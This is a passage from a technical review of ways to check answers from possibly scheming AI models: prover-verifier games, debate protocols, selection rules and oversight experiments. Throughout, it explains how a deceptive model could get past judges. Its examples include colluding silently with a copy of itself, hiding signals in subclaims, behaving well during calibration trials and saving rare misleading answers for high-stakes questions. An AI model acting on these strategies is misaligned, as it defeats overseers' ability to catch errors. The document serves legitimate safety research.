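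Blum and Kannan assumed that the program's answer to a query doesn't depend on earlier queries. A scheming model might adapt its answers based on earlier queries, so a judge that relies on this assumption has to put each query to a fresh copy of the model.

### Training a judge to demand proof

Freivalds' check relies on a mathematician having found a test for one particular problem. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether neural networks could discover such tests by playing a game. The judge and the prover both see a yes-or-no question, the prover sends a message, and the judge gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each player tries to minimise a loss:

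judge's loss = average of −log(probability the judge gives to the correct answer)

prover's loss = average of −log(probability the judge gives to "yes")

The prover always argues for "yes", so it cooperates with the judge when the correct answer is yes and opposes it when the correct answer is no. In one example, the judge must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the sign's coordinates, and the judge learns to look there. If there is no sign, the prover sends the location of the most convincing patch, and the judge rejects it.

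The outcome depends on who chooses a strategy first. Suppose the prover does, and half the claims are true. If its messages reveal nothing, a judge that can't solve the problem alone will answer 50% every time, and the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If its messages let the judge give 99% to true claims and 1% to false ones, the prover's loss rises to about 2.3, almost all of it from the false claims. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information, a strategy Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

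If the judge chooses its rule first, it has to allow for the prover's best response. Anil and colleagues assume that the judge can choose a complete and sound rule. Any other rule gives it a higher loss once the prover adapts, so it picks a complete and sound one. The prover then gains nothing from false proofs and does best by giving real ones where they exist. Anil and colleagues prove that, when the judge commits before seeing the question and before the prover chooses, the equilibria of the game are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

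They compared eight orders of play, and only the two that meet this condition worked fully. If both players choose at the same time, before seeing the question, the equilibria include a good protocol but also one in which the judge ignores the prover. If the judge sees the question before choosing, it can adopt a rule that always gives the right answer to that question and learn nothing about checking proofs.

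This result matters for how developers train judges, because training a judge on answers that a generator has already produced amounts to letting the prover go first. A generator that adapts afterwards may find errors that the training didn't cover. A judge can still commit to a rule without revealing the random choices it will make, as when it uses Freivalds' public rule with secret random vectors.

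Anil and colleagues' theorem covers a prover that sends one message and doesn't randomise. Hammond and Adam-Day show that relaxing the theorem's restrictions can break the match between equilibria and valid proofs. They restore it by letting the players exchange several messages and by replacing the average loss with the loss on the worst question. A single message limits the judge to problems in which every "yes" answer has a short written proof. With a longer exchange, the judge can in theory check answers to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long.

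The equilibrium is hard to reach. One can measure a judge's average performance from training data, but Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a good average gives a good worst case only under regularity conditions that may not hold. One can instead train another network to search for the hardest questions, but that network has to be good at finding them. Hammond and Adam-Day also caution that their methods lose the strength of the underlying theory when applied to machine learning systems, and that the training partly teaches a powerful prover to mislead. A judge trained this way may be harder to fool, but its soundness still has to be proved.

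### Checking a claimed error rate

A prover can also help a judge measure how often a model is wrong. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) consider a model owner who claims a particular error rate, such as 20%. The judge should accept the claim if it is nearly right and reject it if it is off by more than a set amount. The gap, g, is the difference between the inaccuracy in the claim that the judge must tolerate and the inaccuracy it must catch.

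In a simple protocol, the judge draws a number of fresh questions proportional to 1/g² and sends them to the owner, who evaluates the model's answer to each and returns the verdicts. The judge checks that their average is close to the claimed rate, then evaluates 12/g randomly chosen answers itself. If the owner has misreported a fraction g/4 of the verdicts, the judge has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false verdict. Ignoring constant factors, a gap of 1% requires 10,000 questions but only 100 evaluations by the judge.

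The saving applies only to evaluations. Couteau and colleagues prove that the judge needs on the order of 1/g² fresh questions however long it talks to the prover, provided the rates aren't close to 0% or 100%. A dishonest owner can behave exactly as an honest one would if the claim were true, so the judge can tell whether the claim is true only from its own sample. This is like telling apart two coins whose biases differ by about g, which takes about 1/g² flips.

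The judge needs fewer questions when the claimed error rate is near zero. If the owner claims that the model is never wrong, 300 correct answers in a row rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The judge also needs only about 1/g questions if both parties can produce them with a public program whose random inputs they can choose, but the result then applies only to questions from that program.

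This helps when a judge's evaluations are reliable but resource-intensive. It doesn't help when the judge makes mistakes, because the judge's own evaluations define what counts as wrong. The certified rate is also an average for one fixed model, so a scheming model could meet it while concentrating its wrong answers on the questions that matter most to its goals.

### Adding an opponent

Interactive proofs need a claim with an exact mathematical definition, but checking a contract or a research plan involves human judgement at many points. Theorists model that judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the intuition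 behind a more recent proof of this limit. If the result depends on every answer from the oracle, and the answers follow no pattern, a judge facing a single prover has to check them all.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way round this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). One model defends an answer, a second attacks it, and a judge decides who won. Suppose the first model claims that a chain of a million steps leads to "yes". It states the result at the halfway point, and its opponent picks the half that contains an error. They divide that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. A step can be a question for a person to answer, so the method still works when the reasoning depends on human judgement.

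Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that when two debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Polynomial here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy, but they recognised that this might not be true in every setting.

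### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example involving prime numbers.

Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so the opponent knows at least one of these claims is false. But finding the false one means finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time, so the opponent has to guess. With ten intervals per round and six rounds, guessing leads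 to a particular factor about one time in a million.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument of this form, because the same argument is correct when the number really is prime. Giving both debaters the same ability doesn't help either, because the dishonest one makes the argument without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano's problem also arose in experiments.

### Writing out every step

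Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by making the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent reads it and names one step it says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If every step is easy to check, the opponent can find a false one by going through them. The dishonest debater in the prime-number example would have to write out every trial division, which would take far too long.

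Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any computation of T steps. The honest debater needs time that grows only slightly faster than T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The version with a full written argument uses cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question copies of each model that don't communicate with one another.

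A further theorem covers questions that people answer differently. At each step, the first debater states how likely a person is to answer yes, and the opponent can stop the debate if it disagrees. The judge then asks many people that question and compares the share who answer yes with the stated probability. For example, if a debater excludes a study from a review and predicts that three quarters of people would find the study flawed, the debater wins if about three quarters do.

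This theorem assumes that small errors don't build up. If each answer's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result must shift by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements grows with K², and for some computations K is as large as T, which removes the saving. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers for a disputed step. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and the constants behind it are probably far larger than necessary, but the theorem is still far from a practical procedure.

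Both theorems also assume that a complete argument of manageable length exists and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. A strong model may reach a correct conclusion without being able to set out such an argument, in which case the judge has no proof to accept.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, keeps the shorter, step-by-step form of debate, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

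Suppose one of q subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. The dishonest prover can win much only by choosing a subclaim where this estimate is badly wrong. Because it doesn't know which subclaim is false, it will probably choose a true one, where the estimate is off by only 1/q, and gain little.

The protocol can reject correct arguments, because an estimator can also give low probabilities to true subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Here ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If a conclusion needs support from a simple majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4. If an argument fails when any one of its q steps fails, ρ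 is q, which makes long mathematical proofs fragile.

With d rounds of subdivision, an honest prover that knows the answers and has a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. For any prover, some estimator of limited size can hold the average payoff to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that is right half the time averages at most about half the honest prover's guaranteed minimum. Only the honest prover's guarantee requires stability, so the limit on a dishonest prover holds even if its argument is unstable and its subclaims are impossible to check.

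The size of the estimator grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability, after three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

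The most important limitation for choosing a single answer is that this guarantee is an average over questions. The 2023 theorems bound the chance of error on every question, while the 2025 theorem shows that a prover gains by being right on most questions, and the result of any one debate is imperfect evidence about the answer. A prover that is right on 99% of questions can earn nearly the full payoff while lying on the 1% where a wrong answer most helps its goals.

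### Answers that nobody can check step by step

Many answers people want from a strong model have no short checkable proof. A forecast can't be verified until the event, and the merit of a business strategy may never be clear. Claims that something is absent are also hard to prove. An input that makes a program fail shows that it has a bug, but there may be no comparably short proof that it has none. A formal proof covers only the written specification, which may leave out something the user cares about.

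A judge can accept only answers that come with a proof, but then it loses the correct answers that lack one. A schemer can also withhold a proof, just as it can withhold an answer, and soundness doesn't prevent that.

Debate covers more tasks by reducing a long argument to one disputed step, but the judge still has to get that step right. If the judge reliably accepts a certain kind of false step, a dishonest debater can build its argument around one, and the judge will accept the step even when the opponent points to it. The worst-case false-acceptance rate therefore also matters for single steps. It may be much lower than for whole answers, because steps are easier to judge, but the theorems don't show that it is. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions.

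### Opponents on the same side

The debate theorems also assume that the model opposing a false claim is trying to win. Another copy of the generator is the obvious opponent because it is equally capable. But if the generator is scheming, its copy may be scheming too, and may prefer to let the judge accept the wrong answer.

An opponent can collude in this way just by staying silent. In doubly-efficient debate, the user trusts the first model's answer if the opponent raises no objection. Suppose the opponent stays silent about a wrong answer with probability c, and the judge would accept that answer in an honest debate with probability s. The judge then accepts the wrong answer with probability c + (1 − c) × s. If s is 1% and c is 30%, this probability is about 31%, nearly all of it due to collusion. A trial may not reveal this collusion, because the opponent could object to ordinary mistakes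 and stay silent only on the few questions where silence serves its goals.

Whether debaters are likely to collude depends on their goals. Training rewards each debater for defeating the other, so a model that mainly pursues its own reward has a reason to expose its copy. Copies that pursue the same outcome in the world have a reason to cooperate, and they may not need to communicate, since each can predict what the other would do. They might also signal to each other in the debate itself. The 2025 paper's list of unsolved problems includes the possibility that debaters could hide information in subclaims.

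Some proof systems tolerate collusion. In a multi-prover interactive proof, the judge questions two provers separately and compares their answers. Hammond and Adam-Day include a version in which neither prover has to be honest, and the two can agree on a joint strategy in advance and share random numbers, as long as they can't communicate during the questioning. Two copies of a scheming model fit this description well if the judge keeps them apart. But the theory covers formally defined problems, so this method doesn't replace debate where the answer depends on human judgement.

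The judge could instead use an opponent from a different developer, or a weaker model it has more reason to trust. Such an opponent is less likely to share the generator's goals, and so more likely to report the flaws it finds. But it may also be less capable than the generator, and a weaker critic will miss some flaws that an equal one would find.

### Doing without the opponent

Chen and colleagues avoid collusion between debaters by returning to a single prover. Single-prover proofs are limited by tasks in which one human answer can change the result, so they consider robust tasks, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the answers change. A dishonest prover then has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers to change the result, and the judge can catch it by checking a random sample of them.

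In one of their protocols, the number of human judgements is proportional to 1/ε, or about 100 when ε is 1%, regardless of how many the full task would take. It is secure against provers limited to polynomial time. Other protocols are secure against provers with unlimited computing power but require more work from the judge. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement where people make mistakes, since a result that a few mistaken answers could overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

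This suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, but not tasks in which a single flaw is decisive, and a schemer that needs only one flaw would choose such a task. For example, if a contract has 500 passages that must all be correct, and nine people read each passage, changing five of the 4,500 opinions could reverse the verdict on one passage and therefore on the contract. The fraction ε is then about 0.1%, so the judge would need around 1,000 checks, which is more than the number of passages.

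## The case that intent adds little to ordinary optimisation

The worst-case argument and the proof-based methods are both designed for a generator that is trying to mislead the judge. Some researchers think intent matters less than these approaches assume. They argue that training and selection on a flawed score already favour answers that look right, so most misleading answers will come from models that aren't scheming. They recommend improving the score and selecting less aggressively.

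### Plausible error as the larger problem

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) makes this argument about AI systems that help with alignment research, the study of how to make more powerful AI systems do what people intend. He expects them to produce a lot of "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers might not notice, because nobody can safely test a plan for aligning a superintelligence by building one.

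Wentworth's explanation is that a search usually finds an argument that sounds good to a particular group of researchers before it finds a real solution, because such arguments are much easier to find. Asking the system to criticise its own proposal, or to prove that the proposal will work, can produce more arguments of the same kind. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early systems scheme successfully, but he thinks most of the danger comes from other problems, much of it from errors that nobody catches.

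One participant in the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research* traces the problem to training. Where answers are hard to check, evaluators have predictable biases, and an answer that suits those biases can outscore a good one. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so it selects for such answers. The same model could produce slop in these fields and real breakthroughs where answers are easy to check.

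Another participant replies that a model able to do the research would know it was producing slop. If so, the line between error and deception is less clear than Wentworth's argument implies. A model that knowingly submits poor work because it will score well is reward-seeking, meaning that it adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model need not be scheming, because it may have no goal beyond scoring well.

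Buck Shlegeris, who works on safeguards against scheming models, replied that stopping such models from sabotaging research is still clearly worthwhile. He also thinks getting useful research from a scheming model may take different techniques from getting it from an honest one. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or comparatively easy to fix, while Shlegeris expects the opposite.

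Neither gives data on how often either problem occurs. Even if plausible error is far more common, anyone choosing a selection method also needs to know how much more damage a schemer could do under the same judge.

### How selection finds overrated answers

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the judge has usually overrated the candidate it scores highest.

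Suppose the judge's score is an answer's quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The top-scoring answer out of 100 has an average score of about 3.5, half of which is error, so the judge overrates it by about 1.8 on average. Deliberately choosing the answer with the largest error from the same 100 would give an average error of about 2.5. Ordinary selection therefore produces about 70% of the overestimate that deliberate selection would.

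The two cases differ more in what the user gets. Ordinary selection returns an answer that is overrated but still 1.8 standard deviations better than average, while deliberate selection for error returns one of average quality. A schemer that also writes the candidates can make the answer much worse than average.

### Strong models that are wrong where the weak one is unsure

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that the weaker model would be badly placed to catch. They used two datasets of human preferences between pairs of responses, mostly about harmlessness. They trained a weak model on a third of each dataset, had it label another third, trained a strong model on those labels, and tested both models on the rest.

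Their measure uses a confidence score between 0 and 1, which compares the average probability per word-piece that a model gives to the two responses. A score above 0.5 means that this average is higher for the response people preferred. At 0.25, the average for the rejected response is about three times that for the preferred one.

Osooli and colleagues call an error "blind-spot deception" when the strong model scores below 0.25 and the weak model scores between 0.25 and 0.75, meaning that the strong model is wrong with high confidence and the weak model is uncertain. The definition uses only these two scores and a human label, so an error can qualify without any intent to mislead, even if the strong model could not have identified the right answer.

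The table gives the share of the strong model's errors that fit this definition. Imitation here means fine-tuning on preferred responses.

| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | HH-RLHF dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

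Training the strong model by reinforcement learning gave a higher share than imitation in all four comparisons, which fits the view that optimising a flawed signal produces these errors. The weak model also mattered, but its effect differed between the datasets. When the strong model was trained by reinforcement learning, training the weak model the same way gave a higher share on one dataset and a lower share on the other.

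The share also rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence scores. The rank correlation was 0.93 across the eight settings, and 0.89 without the most extreme one. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variance as a warning sign, though they call the evidence exploratory because they had only eight settings and one family of models. Part of the correlation probably comes from how the share is defined, because only scores far from the midpoint count and a model with widely spread scores has more of them.

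The study shows that ordinary training can leave a strong model confidently wrong on questions where a weak judge has little basis for objecting. The results don't establish that these errors are concentrated in the weak model's blind spots. If the weak model is unsure about almost everything, it will be unsure about almost every question the strong model gets confidently wrong. A test for concentration would compare the share of the strong model's confident errors on which the weak model is unsure with how often the weak model is unsure in general.

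### What any selection rule can achieve

If the problem is too much optimisation of a flawed score, developers can respond by changing how they select. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how well any selection rule can do with a given judge. For a single question, they assume a fixed generator that produces answer y with probability π(y). The answer has a true quality, which nobody observes, and a score from the judge. They measure the judge's error on the generator's own answers:

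ε² = average over the generator's answers of (score − true quality)²

They then compare the selected answer with those from a better source, π*, and measure how far that source is from the generator:

C = average over answers from π* of π*(y)/π(y)

If π* draws only from the best 1% of the generator's answers, in their usual proportions, C is 100. Huang and colleagues also use the word coverage for this property, which differs from the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct.

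They prove that every selection rule, however much computing it uses, can fall short of such a source by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

For example, if quality runs from 0 to 1, the judge's typical error is 0.02 and C is 100, the shortfall can be at least 0.05. The theorem describes the worst case among judges with that average error, so a particular judge may do better.

Best-of-N can match this limit up to constant factors, but only if N is well chosen and no answer is much more likely under π* than under the generator. Its quality falls when N is too large. Huang and colleagues therefore propose InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises selection for making any answer much more likely than the generator does. With a suitable penalty, it matches the limit in general and doesn't deteriorate as N grows. In a test on grade-school mathematics, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while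 InferenceTimePessimism's didn't fall.

### Stopping at the peak

Khalaf and colleagues keep the usual selection methods but limit how strongly those methods optimise, which they call hedging. They convert the judge's scores to percentiles, which spreads the generator's answers evenly between 0 and 1, and assume a fixed relationship between an answer's percentile and its average true quality. They prove that expected quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows, so if it rises and then falls, it has only one peak.

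Suppose quality equals the percentile up to 0.95 but is zero for the top 5% of scores. The expected quality of the best of n is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1)

This is 0.45 for one candidate, peaks at 0.62 for four, and falls to 0.07 for fifty.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a sample of answers that have both judge scores and true scores. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero the choice is random, and when λ is very large it becomes ordinary best-of-n.

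In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading for only the top 5%. With about 50 candidates or more, tuned soft best-of-n achieved roughly 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. Tuning can't help if higher scores always mean lower quality, because the best setting is then to ignore the score and pick at random. Tuning also requires true scores at least once, and these are hard to get where a weak judge is most useful.

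### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) start from the idea that a judge is reliable on typical answers and unreliable on unusual ones. They train a small network to reproduce the judge's internal representation of the generator's typical answers. The network's error is small on answers similar to those it was trained on and larger on unfamiliar ones. They subtract a multiple of this error from the judge's score, then choose the candidate with the highest result.

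They tested this with up to 512 candidates per problem from a small Llama model. On grade-school mathematics problems, plain best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%, so the penalty removed most of the decline.

The penalty also helped on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, although the network had trained only on mathematics. With 512 candidates, accuracy was 1.7% using the judge's score alone and 11.0% with the penalty added. Choosing by familiarity alone gave 22.1%, so including the judge's score lowered accuracy on these tasks.

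Yu and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which true quality is a linear function of an answer's features. They prove that, under strong conditions on the judge and the networks, the gap in quality between the selected answer and the best candidate becomes negligible relative to the best candidate's quality as N grows.

### Choosing at random from the top

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a simpler rule that provably removes overoptimisation in its setting. The rule draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top-scoring 1/M. With 1,000 candidates and M = 20, it picks at random from the 50 highest-scoring.

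They measure success by the win rate, which is how often the selected answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the generator. They also measure the judge's error, ε, by comparisons, as the share of pairs of the generator's answers that it puts in the wrong order. Up to constant factors, they prove that the rule's win rate falls short of that of a better source by at most

Mε + 1/N + (the share of π* that M-fold reweighting of the generator can't reproduce)

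The first term grows with N for best-of-N but depends only on M here, so extra candidates can't make the guarantee worse. Sriraman and Block also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for the win rate. They therefore expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers don't need protection against drawing too many candidates.

The proof also gives a lower bound on the true win rate. By the judge's scores, a random pick from the top 1/M of the generator's answers beats a fresh draw with probability 1 − 1/(2M). If the judge misorders a fraction ε of pairs, the true win rate can be lower than this by at most Mε. For example, if the judge misorders one pair in 1,000 and M is 20, the true win rate is at least 97.5% − 2%, or 95.5%.

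With the best choice of M, the guaranteed win rate is 1 − √(2ε), which falls quickly as the judge gets worse. If the judge misorders one pair in ten, the guarantee is only 55%, and at one in eight it is 50%, no better than a random answer. Real selection may do much better than this bound, but a weak judge's measured error will often be too large for the bound to be useful.

Taylor's quantilizer has the same form, with q = 1/M. She proposed it for agents whose objective leaves out something people care about. MIRI's example is a system told to make money on the stock market, whose objective gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If harm is never negative, expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

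### When the generator controls the source

All these methods take the source of candidates as given. All except the quantilizer also require that the judge be accurate on answers from that source, or that someone has measured its errors on them. Many of the theorems hold for any fixed source, including a scheming generator, but they depend on the judge's error on the answers the generator gives in actual use. Developers can measure the judge's error only on answers from a trial.

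Retraining an ordinary generator also changes its errors, but the new ones will show up in a fresh trial because the generator is not trying to hide them. A schemer that can recognise a trial may withhold its misleading answers until the trial is over. Intent therefore adds little where developers can keep measuring the errors that matter, but a great deal where the generator can hide those errors.

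If a schemer answers honestly while developers calibrate HedgeTune, true quality may keep rising with the number of candidates, and HedgeTune will then return a large number. Sampling that many candidates later lets the schemer get a misleading answer selected even if it rarely writes one.

The familiarity penalty is also vulnerable, because its network learns what is typical from the generator's own answers. A schemer can make a certain kind of wrong answer look familiar by including examples of it in that training data. Developers could train the network on a trusted model's answers instead, but it might then penalise good answers that only the stronger generator could write.

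Another limitation of the bound by Huang and colleagues is that it compares selection only with sources that the generator covers. If the generator never answers a question correctly, every candidate is wrong, but the bound can still be small.

The limit on how far selection can raise an answer's probability does survive. Suppose each draw has at most a probability p of being misleading. Among N candidates, the expected number of misleading ones is at most Np. The rule that picks at random from the top N/M gives each candidate at most an M/N chance of selection, so it returns a misleading answer with probability at most

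Np × M/N = Mp

This holds for any judge, including one that ranks every misleading answer first. The table assumes this worst case. For best-of-N, the upper bound is Np. The last column gives the limit as the number of candidates grows.

| Share of draws that mislead | Best-of-100 returns one | Best-of-1,000 returns one | Random choice from the top 5% returns one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
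| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | nearly 100% | 20.0% |
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | nearly 100% | 100% |

Choosing at random from the top-scoring outputs therefore means that a scheming generator must mislead more often to succeed often. This makes the generator easier to catch by checking single draws, but random choice gives no protection if the generator misleads on one draw in twenty.

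This guarantee is useful only if p is known to be small. If someone carefully checks m random draws and finds nothing misleading, p is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Keeping the chance of a misleading answer below 1% requires about 6,000 clean draws for a random choice from the top 5%, 30,000 for best-of-100, and 300,000 for best-of-1,000. The checker also has to recognise misleading answers that the weak judge would accept, and the generator must not be able to tell the checked draws from the rest.

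Even then, the check limits how often the generator misleads but not how much harm it does, because a schemer can save its rare misleading answers for the questions that matter most.

Misleading answers are more likely to be rare if the candidates come from careful people or a trusted model. But selection can then only return answers that this source would sometimes give, so the user loses most of the benefit of a stronger generator.

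## Whether a motive to mislead does more harm than ordinary error

To test the claim that intent adds little harm beyond ordinary error, researchers can keep the judge the same and change only the aim of whatever writes or picks the answers. The closest experiments are small, and in all of them the researchers supply the motive to mislead.

### Selection that slightly favours worse reasoning

In an early experiment of this kind, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, had a small model that is weak at mathematics write many solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. He trained a classifier to tell the solutions that reach the right answer from those that don't. When he chose the solution with the highest classifier score, accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, which is ordinary overoptimisation.

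He then gave the selection a motive. A second classifier, built on a much stronger mathematics model, also scored each solution, and the system chose the candidate with the highest value of

(1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score

When ε is zero, this is ordinary best-of-N. When ε is small, the choice still mostly follows the weak score, but among candidates with similar weak scores it favours the one the strong classifier rates worse. Roger found that correctness dropped substantially before the weak score fell noticeably. He concluded that the user would be better off selecting less hard in this setting.

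A simple model shows why the two numbers differ. Suppose that the weak score and the true quality follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, that the strong score measures quality exactly, and that the system picks one of 100 candidates. The table gives the average result in standard deviations above a random candidate.

| ε | Weak score of the chosen answer | True quality of the chosen answer |
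|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.49 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 2.43 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 0.21 |

At ε = 0.2, the weak score is only 3% lower than without the motive, but 45% of the gain in quality is lost. For small ε, the loss in score grows with ε² while the loss in quality grows with ε, so a slight preference for worse answers barely lowers the score.

Roger warns against reading much into the experiment. Its adversary is the scorer, and he sees little reason to use an untrusted model for scoring when the weak score is available directly. The untrusted model is usually the generator, which would have to write subtly wrong reasoning, and he thinks this is probably harder than recognising it among finished solutions. He adds that best-of-N doesn't reproduce what happens in training, and that mathematics is not much like the reasoning people find hard to evaluate. His result is best read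 as a measure of how far a better-informed selector could exploit a weak score, which leaves open whether a generator could do the same.

### A word game with a flawed judge

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) also gives a generator a motive to mislead. The task is a simplified version of Codenames, a party game about word association. Each board has six good words and four bad ones. The generator gives a one-word clue, and an embedding model, which measures how similar words are in meaning, guesses words from most to least similar to the clue until it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

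The judges are short programs that estimate this score by asking which of two words is closer to the clue. A flawless judge checks every word and always gets the true score. The researchers also wrote three flawed judges:

- A lazy judge skips two of the six good words, so it sometimes underestimates the score.
- A negligent judge skips two of the four bad words, so it sometimes overestimates the score.
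- A biased judge halves the similarity of two of the bad words, which has much the same effect as skipping them.

Without a motive, the generator's reward is the judge's score. With one, the generator earns more when the flawed judge's score exceeds that of a flawless reference judge, and the reward doesn't change where the two agree. The simplest formula with this property is

reward = judge's score + λ × (judge's score − reference score)

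where λ is zero without the motive and grows with its strength. The researchers report their main results at strengths of 0 and 0.75, on their own scale.

They tested two generators. The first was Llama-2 7B, an open language model, which they trained by reinforcement learning separately for each condition and tested on 4,096 random games. The second was a best-of-N search that draws random clues from a word list, eight per game in the main results, and submits one with the highest reward. The search only chooses among ready-made clues, as in Roger's experiment, while the trained model has to come up with a misleading clue itself.

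| Generator and judge | True score without motive | True score with motive | Judge's score without motive | Judge's score with motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, flawless judge | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| Search, negligent judge | 2.16 | 1.12 | 4.16 | 3.83 |
| Search, negligent judge with critiques | 3.07 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Trained model, flawless judge | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
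| Trained model, negligent judge | 2.78 | 1.73 | 4.22 | 4.00 |

For the search, the judge's ordinary errors alone lower the true score by 0.93, and a motive to mislead lowers it by a further 1.04. For the trained model, the two losses are 0.51 and 1.05. The motive roughly doubles the total loss for the search and triples it for the trained model.

The judge's own score falls by only 8% and 5%. Even with the motive, it is well above the score a flawless judge gives an honest generator, so a user who saw only this score would think the system was doing very well. In a random game, a clue chosen without looking at the board would average 1.2 good words, because each of the six good words has a one-in-five chance of ranking ahead of all four bad ones. The search with the motive averages 1.12, so the motive removes the whole benefit of searching.

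The pattern was similar when the judge skipped only one bad word and the motive was half as strong. The true score fell by about 0.65 and the judge's score by about 0.05.

The harm was easier to see when the judge's flaw lowered its estimates. With the lazy judge, the motive to mislead cut the search's true score from 2.85 to 1.58, and the judge's score also fell, from 2.18 to 1.56. Because this judge skips good words, the search couldn't inflate its score above the true one. It could only narrow the judge's underestimate, which it did by giving worse clues. The judge's estimates therefore became more accurate, matching the true score in 98% of games instead of 47%. How well a judge's score hides a motive to mislead depends on whether the judge overestimates or underestimates, and a generator can keep its motive hidden only if the judge overrates some bad answers.

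#### Covering the flaw

In the version with critiques, the generator names the words it expects its clue to pick out, and a critic objects that some bad word will come up before one of them. The judge only has to check the objections, so its habit of skipping bad words no longer matters. The motive to mislead also has little effect. The search scores 3.07 with or without it, and the trained model drops only from 2.95 to 2.87.

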